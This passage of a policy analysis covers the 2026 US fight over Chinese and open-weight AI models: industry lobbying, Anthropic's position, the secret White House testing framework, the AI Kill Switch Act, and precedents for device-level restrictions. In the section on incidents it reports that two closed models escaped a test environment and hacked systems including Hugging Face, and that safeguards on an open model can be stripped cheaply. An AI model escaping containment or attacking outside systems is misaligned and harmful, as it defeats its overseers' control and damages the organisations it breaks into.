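- **21 July:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.
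- **22 July:** Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) recounts. Bessent threatened sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected the accusation, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.
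- **23 July:** British and American government testers reported that K3's hacking ability was well below that of other frontier models.
- **24 July:** Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published their open letter.

Nearly 200 start-ups in a new group, the Little Tech Association, had already asked President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for continued access to open models from any country. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* says they wanted targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports their warning that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

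The larger companies were more diplomatic. Their letter did not mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal technique. They accepted that companies could have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying, but wanted narrow legal remedies for it.

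Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* counted 77 signatories in late July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft put the total at more than 270 a day later.

### Testing the list against the exposure table

The published list makes it possible to compare what companies did with what their accounts suggested they would do. The table below sorts the main signatories by layer, using the earlier estimates of a release licence's effect. Some companies belong to several layers, so another reader might place a few differently.

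| Layer | Expected effect of a release licence | Among the first 25 | Signed by 3 August | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Loss | Nvidia | AMD, Intel, Groq, SambaNova | Qualcomm |
| Server and PC makers | Moderate loss | Dell | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo | |
| Large clouds | Small loss | Microsoft | Amazon, Google | Oracle |
| Smaller hosts | Large loss | None | Together AI, Fireworks AI, CoreWeave and at least 12 others | |
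| Operating-system makers | Little change | Microsoft | Google | Apple |
| Closed developers | Gain | None | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Open developers | Large loss | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection | Nous Research, Liquid AI and others | Thinking Machines |
| Google and Meta as developers | Unclear | Meta | Google | |

The launch-day list fitted the estimates fairly well. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all absent. Amazon, AMD, Intel and the smaller hosts were also absent, but they signed later. An early absence may only mean that the organisers had not yet asked a company or that its lawyers were slow.

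The final list of signers is a poor test of the estimates. Of the two leading closed developers, the estimates wrongly put OpenAI among the non-signers, while a guess that every company would sign would have been wrong about Anthropic. Neither method explains why Apple, Qualcomm and Oracle did not sign. The estimates also use company accounts from after July, so they were not a true forecast.

The estimates did better on who would take the lead, because Nvidia had the most dollars at stake. But they missed the customers, who want cheap models just as chip makers want cheap software. Seventeen of the first 25 signatories have no row in the table: Hugging Face, ten companies that mostly build on AI or use it, three investors and three non-profits or associations. The president of Replit, one of the first signatories, which sells a tool for building apps, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies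 say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". DoorDash signed while two House committees were investigating its use of them.

A company's absence from the letter also does not prove that it disagreed. Thinking Machines, which publishes open weights, did not sign, but three days later it was a founding member of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for cyber defence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) lists more than 25 other founders. The available accounts do not explain why Apple, Qualcomm and Oracle were absent, and all three probably had less to lose than Nvidia.

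OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. One OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). OpenAI then signed over the weekend of 25 July. It said that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework that could evaluate new models quickly.

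Forlini offers a commercial reason for the change. OpenAI had worked closely with the government before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the same month that an export order forced Anthropic to switch off two models. A company in that position might fear any precedent that lets officials choose which models are sold, even one that hurt its competitors first. The letter did not mention China, so signing it did not contradict the private lobbying against Chinese models that the *New York Times* reported.

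### Anthropic's answer and the safety dispute

Late on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on the company's website why Anthropic had not signed. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban. He wrote that keeping American businesses from using open models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not address two greater dangers.

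Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, since the worst model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also fears misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, for which open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers lose control of them after release.

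Amodei asked the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He also wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release, with less capable models from start-ups and universities exempt. He thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might co-operate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest.

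In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. In practice, the tests would favor closed developers, because a closed developer that fails can add monitoring and try again, while an open one can't. Anthropic could therefore gain from such a rule even without a ban on open-weight models.

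The open letter also argues for open weights on safety grounds. Closed models can be stolen or misused, and they can fail in ways outsiders never see. If a few companies control all advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. When weights are public, many researchers can examine a model, find its flaws and build protections. Defenders also need models as capable as those their attackers use, and hospitals or banks may want to run them on their own machines.

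The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that under restrictions, American researchers would lose the chance to test Chinese models while everyone else kept using them.

Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customer control, but disputed that wider access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely" and used biology as the example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The balance may be better for defenders in computer security, where a defender with the same model can find a flaw and patch it first.

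The letter's comparison with open-source software works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. Anyone who finds a bug in published code can read the faulty line and send out a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A corrected model also does not replace the copies that people have already downloaded.

Incidents have provided evidence for both sides of the debate over open weights. In July two of OpenAI's closed models escaped a test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, according to Hugging Face, which they broke into. OpenAI's control over the weights did not prevent the attack, and Hugging Face had to use an open model to investigate it.

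By autumn the evidence against open weights was stronger than in July. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that in September an American developer found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

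In the bank breaches, an attacker used an open-weight model to cause serious harm, but the breaches do not show that the attacker would have failed with a closed one. The Commerce Department asked in 2024 about this marginal risk, meaning the risk that open-weight models add beyond closed ones.

### The August framework

Meanwhile the White House was finishing a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release, as President Trump's executive order of 2 June had directed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August.

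The next day officials showed the framework to company staff but refused to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the main terms. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government can review a model for 30 days before release, holding it in a high-security environment and logging everyone who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts an open model after release.

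Of the three companies that commented on the draft, two had been warning officials about open weights, and Anthropic had publicly asked for tests of both open and closed models. The resulting framework covered the companies' own best products but not their cheaper competitors, which would be surprising if the closed labs controlled AI policy.

Nvidia is more likely to have influenced the exemption. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Huang met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before the meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff also took part in the framework talks, where open-source models came up. But nobody outside the talks knows when the exemption entered the draft. If it was already there in June, neither the letter nor Huang's meetings can have produced it.

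Another, simpler explanation is that a voluntary scheme depends on companies that want to please the American government, and Moonshot has little reason to submit a model. Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI policy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". This explains why it leaves out Chinese open-weight models but not why it leaves out American ones, since Meta or Nvidia could submit a model before publishing its weights as easily as OpenAI can.

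It is uncertain whether the exemption helps open developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes the worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exemption also may not last, since Mitchell reported that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering whether to extend the framework to open models. More than two months later the text was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, said the arrangement was in effect a licensing system.

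In an August letter, some senators argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to American models was inadvertently giving buyers more reason to choose Chinese open ones (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A company that had built its product on Anthropic's models in June, for instance, had learned that it could lose access to them overnight, whereas it could keep running a model it had downloaded.

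### Limits that took effect

Restrictions on government use have met much less resistance. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence act to order the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Some other departments and states have banned DeepSeek on their own devices. These rules cost chip makers and cloud companies very little, and none of the accounts describes an industry campaign against them.

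Officials can also discourage private companies from using Chinese models without banning the models. A source told Axios in July that the real change was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and came from purchasing rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on American companies that use them. The House investigation is an example of that pressure. In April 2026 the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China began questioning Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and later added DoorDash. The three companies were using Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

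Congress has been friendlier to American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that by early September Congress had advanced a bill to promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill would benefit Nvidia, Meta and the American start-ups without taking a product away from anyone, so Stigler would expect an industry to welcome it. It had not become law by early December.

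The House committees published their report on 20 November. They compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which an intelligence committee had warned about in 2012 and which later cost about $5 billion to remove. They found that American companies chose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model could compete at that price. The first group of recommendations is therefore headed "Build the American Alternative". The others cover identifying the models companies run, sharing threat information, punishing illicit distillation, and working with allies on lasting rules. The committees did not propose a ban in any of the headings.

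Sharma thinks Washington has drawn the wrong lesson from Huawei. Officials can't remove downloaded weights as they did Huawei's radios, and there is no publicly confirmed case of Beijing using a back door in Huawei's equipment to spy. Huawei's customers instead lost the freedom to change supplier. A company can keep a downloaded model forever, but it will want the next version, which only the developer can provide.

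On 2 December Dille reported on a letter to lawmakers in which the Business Software Alliance said that lower costs from open-weight models were reaching every sector of the economy. The alliance supports some regulation. In July it had asked the Senate for narrow safeguards on frontier models that threaten national security and for a single national standard to override state laws (BSA, *US*, 2026).

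American cloud companies could lose access to Chinese models even though Washington has not restricted them, because Chinese companies and officials could limit supply. Moonshot's licence for K3 already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### Why officials held back

The most detailed account of the summer comes from the *New York Times*, which interviewed more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures, and is summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks discussing sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft,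 Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House, and prepared their case in private calls and messages. After the outcry, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. The outcome looks like a clear win for one group of companies over another, but the administration may have decided to protect open models and punish copying before most of the companies signed anything. Kratsios defended distillation as part of an "open innovation ecosystem" in the same week that he accused Moonshot of theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described this as a new position on the day the letter appeared. Companies could still have lobbied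 officials privately before then.

Diplomacy also played a part. The *Times* found that people in the industry expected no tough measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September. If the visit were the only obstacle, sanctions or blacklisting should have followed soon afterwards. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation by 15 October. This is weak evidence that the White House was not just waiting for the visit to pass, although it may have wanted calm relations for longer.

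Staff changes help explain why the idea of a ban came back, but not why it failed again. Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House advisers who had resisted the 2025 plans, had left by July 2026, and officials worried about national security had grown more vocal. These changes should have made a ban more likely. But Sacks still had influence after giving up an official title, so the belief that openness is safer and better for competition still had a powerful advocate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

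Officials also had reason to doubt that a ban would work. K3's weights were public from 27 July, and Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. The Entity List is poorly suited to such a ban because it mainly restricts what Americans may sell to a listed company. Zhipu was already on the list when it released the most capable open-weight hacking model yet.

The government could enforce a ban on cloud hosting fairly easily, because a few large American companies do most of the hosting and keep records of their customers. Officials dropped that option too, more likely because of the cost to American cloud companies and their customers than because it would be hard to enforce.

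Comparing 2025 with 2026 gives some idea of what the coalition added. In 2025 officials rejected four plans without a large public campaign or an open letter against them. In 2026 they rejected similar plans after a very large campaign, when open models had fewer supporters in the White House and China had a much stronger model. The coalition may have made up for the loss of those supporters, or the plans might have failed anyway. Tensions with Beijing and Sacks's influence were present in both years, so the comparison can't separate their effects from those of company pressure. It does suggest that officials did not need a company campaign to reject the plans in 2025.

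## Operating systems and rules on what runs on a personal device

The plans that American officials dropped in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned Chinese developers and the clouds that host their models. Someone who had already saved a model on a laptop could probably have kept running it. To prevent that, a government would have to require that the laptop block the model, or that a company keep the ability to switch it off remotely.

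No government appears to have proposed either duty for personal devices by early December 2026. The nearest attempts targeted imports and app stores. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics thought it might make downloading DeepSeek's model a crime, but it put no duty on computer makers. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app from their German stores. The app connects to DeepSeek's servers, so removing it would not affect anyone who runs the model on their own computer.

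### What a check would involve

Windows and macOS already check many programs for a developer's signature before opening them. Model weights are harder to check because they are data, a large file of numbers that a program such as LM Studio reads. The operating system would have to recognise the file, calculate a fingerprint (a short number derived from its contents) and look it up in a list.

A list of banned models would fail quickly, because changing a single weight changes a model's ordinary fingerprint. A list of approved models would block altered copies, but it would also block every harmless model that nobody had reviewed. At one hour each, reviewing the 3 million models on Hugging Face would take 1,500 people a full year. Checking a model against the list would be quick, since a computer that reads 2 gigabytes a second could check a 16-gigabyte model in eight seconds.

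Nvidia has used the driver, the software that passes work to a graphics chip, to try to restrict what its cards run. In 2021, because cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, Nvidia made the RTX 3060 recognise Ethereum mining and run it at half speed. Within weeks the company mistakenly published a test driver without the limit, and in 2022 a mining firm released software that removed the limit. Ethereum mining was also easy to single out because it was one fixed calculation. Language models would be harder to detect this way because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, as games, photo editors and scientific programs also do.

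A remote shut-off would require the device to contact a server before or while it ran a model. When a server that Macs use to check developers' certificates slowed down on 12 November 2020, people around the world could not open ordinary apps.

| Where the control sits | Cost to the maker | Cost to the user | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Reviewing models and answering for mistakes | Refusals of harmless models and home-made programs | Another operating system |
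| App store | Reviewing apps that load models | Fewer apps, mainly on phones | Installing from the web on a PC |
| Graphics driver | Telling models apart from other software | Slower or blocked work | An old driver, or the main processor |
| Chip | A new design and years of delay | A dearer machine | Chips already sold |
| Remote shut-off | Servers that must never fail | No offline use, less privacy | A program without the check |

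Most of these controls would be weaker because anyone can rebuild Linux without the check. A government could prevent this by requiring PCs to refuse any operating system without an approved signature. Most PCs sold since 2012 have a feature called Secure Boot that can do this, but owners can usually turn it off. Making it compulsory would stop people from running an operating system they had built themselves. Linux also runs most of the world's servers, so the rule would need a broad exemption for businesses.

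The location checks that some lawmakers want on exported data-centre chips would not help, because they would show where a chip is but not what it is running.

### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. It would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it decided that a serious incident had occurred. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

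A company would have to meet three conditions for the bill to cover it:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism".
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

As drafted, the bill does not cover downloaded copies of a model. If Amazon earned $500 million from hosting a large open-weight model, it would need to be able to stop the model on its own servers. A person running the same model at home would have no duty. A developer that only published the weights probably wouldn't either, since it would not be operating the system for anyone.

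The bill is less clear about a company that both publishes a model's weights and sells access to the model. The company would need the ability to "shut down such technology", and the bill does not limit this requirement to the company's own servers. California's SB 1047 had the same problem until Senator Wiener narrowed it.

The department could also widen the bill's reach by changing its definitions, which it would have to update within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how companies release model weights. But it could not remove the bill's exemption for anyone who runs or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A later rule might therefore cover a business that ran a downloaded model, but not a hobbyist.

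The sponsors were mainly worried about closed models. In August Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The incidents also alarmed the public. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Frazier also complains that kill switch proposals don't make clear what the switches would shut off.

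The bill had not become law by early December, and there is little evidence of which companies supported or opposed it. The open-weights letter came out a day after the bill, but the letter's signatories had little to oppose because the bill does not restrict downloaded copies.

### Copy protection

The best American precedent for a compulsory check on personal computers is a copyright bill that Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced in March 2002. It would have banned the sale of digital media devices without approved copy protection. These included almost any hardware or software that could play or copy a copyrighted work, including PCs and their operating systems. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had about a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have written one.

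Disney and News Corporation supported the bill. Intel, Microsoft, IBM and most of the computer industry opposed it, as did many computer users. It never reached a vote. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, also opposed it, and his opposition alone might have been enough to stop it. In January 2003 the recording industry's trade association joined two technology groups in opposing compulsory copy protection, but the film studios did not.

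The studios did better with a narrower proposal. The broadcast flag was a marker in a digital television signal that would trigger copying restrictions in receivers, so that viewers could not send programmes over the internet. Studios developed the idea with electronics companies including Intel, Sony and Toshiba, which owned a protection technology that other manufacturers might have to license. Philips and several others objected. The FCC adopted the rule in November 2003 for receivers made from July 2005.

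Libraries and consumer groups sued the FCC, and in May 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously struck the rule down. The judges found that Congress had let the FCC regulate the reception of broadcasts, but not what a machine did with a programme afterwards. The rule would also have excluded most open-source television software, because it required receivers to resist tampering by ordinary users, and open-source software lets users change it.

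The studios failed to persuade Congress to restore the flag, but they got much of what they wanted by private agreement. They would release high-definition films only for machines that protected them from copying, so Microsoft built a protected path for video into Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007. Computer makers had fought a law that would have imposed copy protection, but they accepted it when it gave them films that helped sell machines.

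### Apple's photo scanning

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against fingerprints of known child-abuse images, though no law required this. The fingerprints were designed to match even after an image was resized or slightly edited. If an account reached about 30 matches, Apple staff would review the images and report the user.

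Child-safety organisations welcomed the plan, but more than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop it, fearing that governments would demand that Apple add political images to the list. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from iPhones and produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also extended end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data. Apple later said that scanning private storage would create openings for data thieves and could lead to mass surveillance. In December 2024, victims of child abuse sued Apple for dropping the plan.

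A company abandoned a check it had designed itself, even though it faced no legal obstacle. It apparently did so because of pressure from customers, researchers and campaigners, and the episode was not a contest between industries.

### Age checks

Rules on checking children's ages have produced the clearest split between device makers and app makers. Meta, which has no major operating system or app store, wants the companies that have them to be responsible for checking ages. In 2025 Utah and Texas passed laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom*, 2025).

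Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores, opposed these laws. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, reportedly called the governor of Texas to ask for changes or a veto, but the governor signed the bill. The trade association CCIA, whose members include Apple and Google, then sued. On 23 December 2025, nine days before the Texas law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds, and Texas appealed.

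California chose a lighter design in its Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043). When a family sets up a device, the operating system asks a parent for the child's age, then tells apps only whether the child is under 13, 13 to 15 or 16 to 17. Nobody checks the parent's answer. The operating system's maker is not liable for a wrong signal if it made a good-faith effort to comply.

The bill began much stricter, and lawmakers removed its most contentious parts one by one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025) records that the sponsor, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, agreed in July to drop parental consent, partly because of free-speech concerns, and to exclude websites and other online services. Lenovo, which makes PCs, opposed that version because it placed duties on device manufacturers as well as system makers. Amendments on 5 September put those duties on operating-system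 providers alone and delayed the bill's start date (California Legislature, 2025).

Four days later, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' office published the companies' endorsements in *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025). Google called the bill "one of the most thoughtful approaches we've seen thus far", although its own Android would have to carry out the duty. Meta praised it for putting age checks in app stores and operating systems. Apple was not among the endorsers. Bloomberg Government's *App Stores Face Age Verification Task in Cleared California Bill* (2025) reports that the state Senate passed the bill 38–0. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October.

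The timing suggests that Google's support depended on the narrower design, but Google may simply have backed a bill it expected to pass. The Senate voted for it unanimously three days after the endorsements.

California's age-verification law did not account for Linux. It defined an operating-system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the software, which could include volunteers. Penalties run to $2,500 per affected child for negligence, so a failure affecting 1,000 children could cost up to $2.5 million. Apple could easily pay that, but most Linux projects could not. TechRadar's *Linux backlash leads to California law change on age verification* describes worries that the law would be hard to enforce on software with no commercial owner.

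Wicks responded with a second bill, AB 1856. By the time it went to the state Senate in 2026, it exempted most open-source systems, a change EFF attributed to public outrage. Tom's Hardware reported that SteamOS, the Linux-based system on Valve's gaming devices, might still be covered because it comes with a commercial app store. The bill also extended the law to web browsers and websites, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026) shows that two trade groups objected to applying it online.

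Film companies wanted an exception for family accounts on streaming services. The committee instead clarified when an app may rely on its own information about a child's age. The Assembly gave final approval 69–0, and the governor signed AB 1856 on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1856*. The system is due to start in January 2027.

### Do makers accept what they can shape?

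These disputes suggest that makers resist an open-ended duty to police their users but accept one when they can influence its design or pass it to a rival.

| Dispute | Device and system makers | Others involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollings bill, 2002 | Mostly against | Studios for, many users against | Shelved |
| Broadcast flag, 2003–2005 | Split, with some helping to design it | Studios for, libraries and consumer groups against | Adopted, then reversed in court |
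| Photo scanning, 2021–2022 | Apple's own plan | Child-safety groups for, privacy groups against | Abandoned by Apple |
| Utah and Texas app-store laws, 2025 | Apple and Google against | Meta and child-safety groups for | Adopted, with the Texas law blocked in December 2025 |
| California age signal, 2025–2026 | Google for the final version, Lenovo against an earlier one | Meta and child-safety groups for | Weakened, then adopted and amended |

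Intel's part in the broadcast flag and Google's change of tone between Texas and California fit this pattern. Meta's support fits it even better, since the laws would require other companies to do work that Meta might otherwise have to do.

Cost could explain most of the same cases. Asking a parent one question costs companies much less than adding copy protection to every computer. Companies that helped with a design usually ended up with a cheap one, so it is hard to tell whether they valued the influence or the low cost.

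Photoshop's banknote check is a useful comparison. Since 2003 Photoshop has included software, supplied by a group of central banks, that detects images of banknotes and blocks them. No law required this, and Adobe neither designed the check nor gained an advantage over rivals from it. The check was free, covered a short list of images that few customers needed, and did not affect the rest of the product. This suggests that makers will restrict what users can do if the target is narrow enough, even without a say in the design.

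Device makers had limited control over the outcomes. Apple and Google could not stop the Texas legislature from passing its law, which a court later blocked. Libraries and consumer groups defeated the broadcast flag after several large manufacturers had accepted it. These cases weigh against the strong form of the claim, but the weak form still has support because the makers' objections visibly changed the text of the California law.

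### How far the cases carry over to AI

A device check works best when everyone agrees on what it should refuse. Studios can mark their own films, and specialist organisations keep lists of child-abuse images that are illegal almost everywhere. There is no such list of dangerous AI models. The same weights might help a hospital summarise notes and a criminal write malware, and someone would have to decide again whether a model is dangerous after each round of fine-tuning.

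Copyright protection also had the backing of studios, which stood to gain a great deal from it and lobbied for it for years. Closed developers would be the nearest equivalent in AI, but a device check would probably bring them only a small gain. They could take the studios' private route and refuse to put their models on laptops that did not protect the weights from copying, but those laptops could still run other developers' models. Operating-system makers would have little reason to offer more than copy protection. Microsoft would have to police a practice that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has recommended to businesses as a way to control AI costs, as CTech's *Nvidia and Microsoft push Washington to protect open AI models* reports.

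Child safety has much stronger public support than copyright, and the 2026 hacking incidents may have given AI safety some of the same urgency. But the California law that won unanimous votes only requires age information to be shared and doesn't block anything. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought this age signal was safer from a constitutional challenge than the parental-consent rule, which limited access to lawful apps. A rule that blocked AI models would be more like the consent rule, especially if courts decided that model weights were protected speech. The broadcast flag ruling also suggests that an American agency could not impose a device check under its general powers, so supporters would need Congress to pass a new statute.

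The exemption for open-source systems is the part of California's age law that would work least well in a check on AI models. California can exempt most versions of Linux without weakening the age law much, because few children have a Linux computer as their main device. A check on AI models would be aimed partly at people with the technical skill to remove a model's safeguards, who are among the most likely to use Linux already. Lawmakers could keep the exemption and let those people avoid the rule, or remove it and face opposition from the volunteers, server companies and cloud providers that depend on Linux.

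## AI rules on which industry split or lost

The federal government and several states have adopted AI rules over the objections of large companies. In these cases the industry split, lost, or lost and then recovered. No government has required laptops to check AI models.

The rules have different purposes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safety rules, since they make developers plan for disasters and report serious incidents. American limits on chip sales are mainly security and trade rules, intended to keep China's army and AI companies behind. The export order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 relied on trade law, but its motive was close to safety, since officials feared that hackers would misuse the models.

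### The Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country, including India, Poland and Israel, was limited to roughly 50,000 top graphics chips through 2027, or more if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

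The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to many countries if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The department exempted all open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. It judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, and officials had reached a similar view in the Commerce Department's July 2024 report on open weights. The exemption was probably not a concession to Nvidia and its allies, since they were fighting the whole rule.

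Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Oracle and the chip makers' trade association also opposed it, and Microsoft asked the new administration to loosen the limits on countries in its middle tier. Anthropic, the main exception, supported the rule and in April 2025 asked for tighter limits on small orders, which it said smugglers could exploit.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of friendly countries by ranking them in a second tier. President Trump was visiting Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that week, and both wanted far more chips than the rule allowed.

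The government adopted the rule in January and abandoned it in May, though the companies held much the same positions in both months. This contradicts the strong form of the claim, that the companies' alignment decides the outcome. The obvious difference is the change of president. Trump's officials may have listened to Nvidia more than Biden's did, but they also wanted Gulf investment and had little reason to defend a predecessor's rule.

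### The H20 and later chip sales

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia slowed down to sell in China under the limits set in 2023. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for every H20 sale there. NPR reported the same day that officials had dropped the idea after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Huang had access that most executives lack, but it did not stop the rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use, and AMD needed licences for a similar chip.

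In July 2025, after Huang had met Trump again, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks in which the United States wanted rare-earth magnets from China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that Chinese developers who bought American chips would stay dependent on them. Either reason could have led to the change without lobbying, though Nvidia made the same argument as Sacks.

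The reversal earned Nvidia little. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter ending October 2025.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the revenue. The newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia most wanted to sell there, stayed off limits. A January 2026 rule required H200 exporters to certify that American customers would not face shortages, and limited shipments to China to half the volume they sold in the United States.

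### Chip buyers against a chip seller

The clause about American customers resembles a bill that Nvidia had already defeated. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The bill was mainly a trade rule justified on security grounds.

The companies split according to what they sold. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of AI chips and often could not get enough, backed the bill, as did Anthropic. Nvidia opposed it, saying that American customers were not short of chips. The White House also opposed it. The Senate put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators in early December, and negotiators left the measure out of the final text days later.

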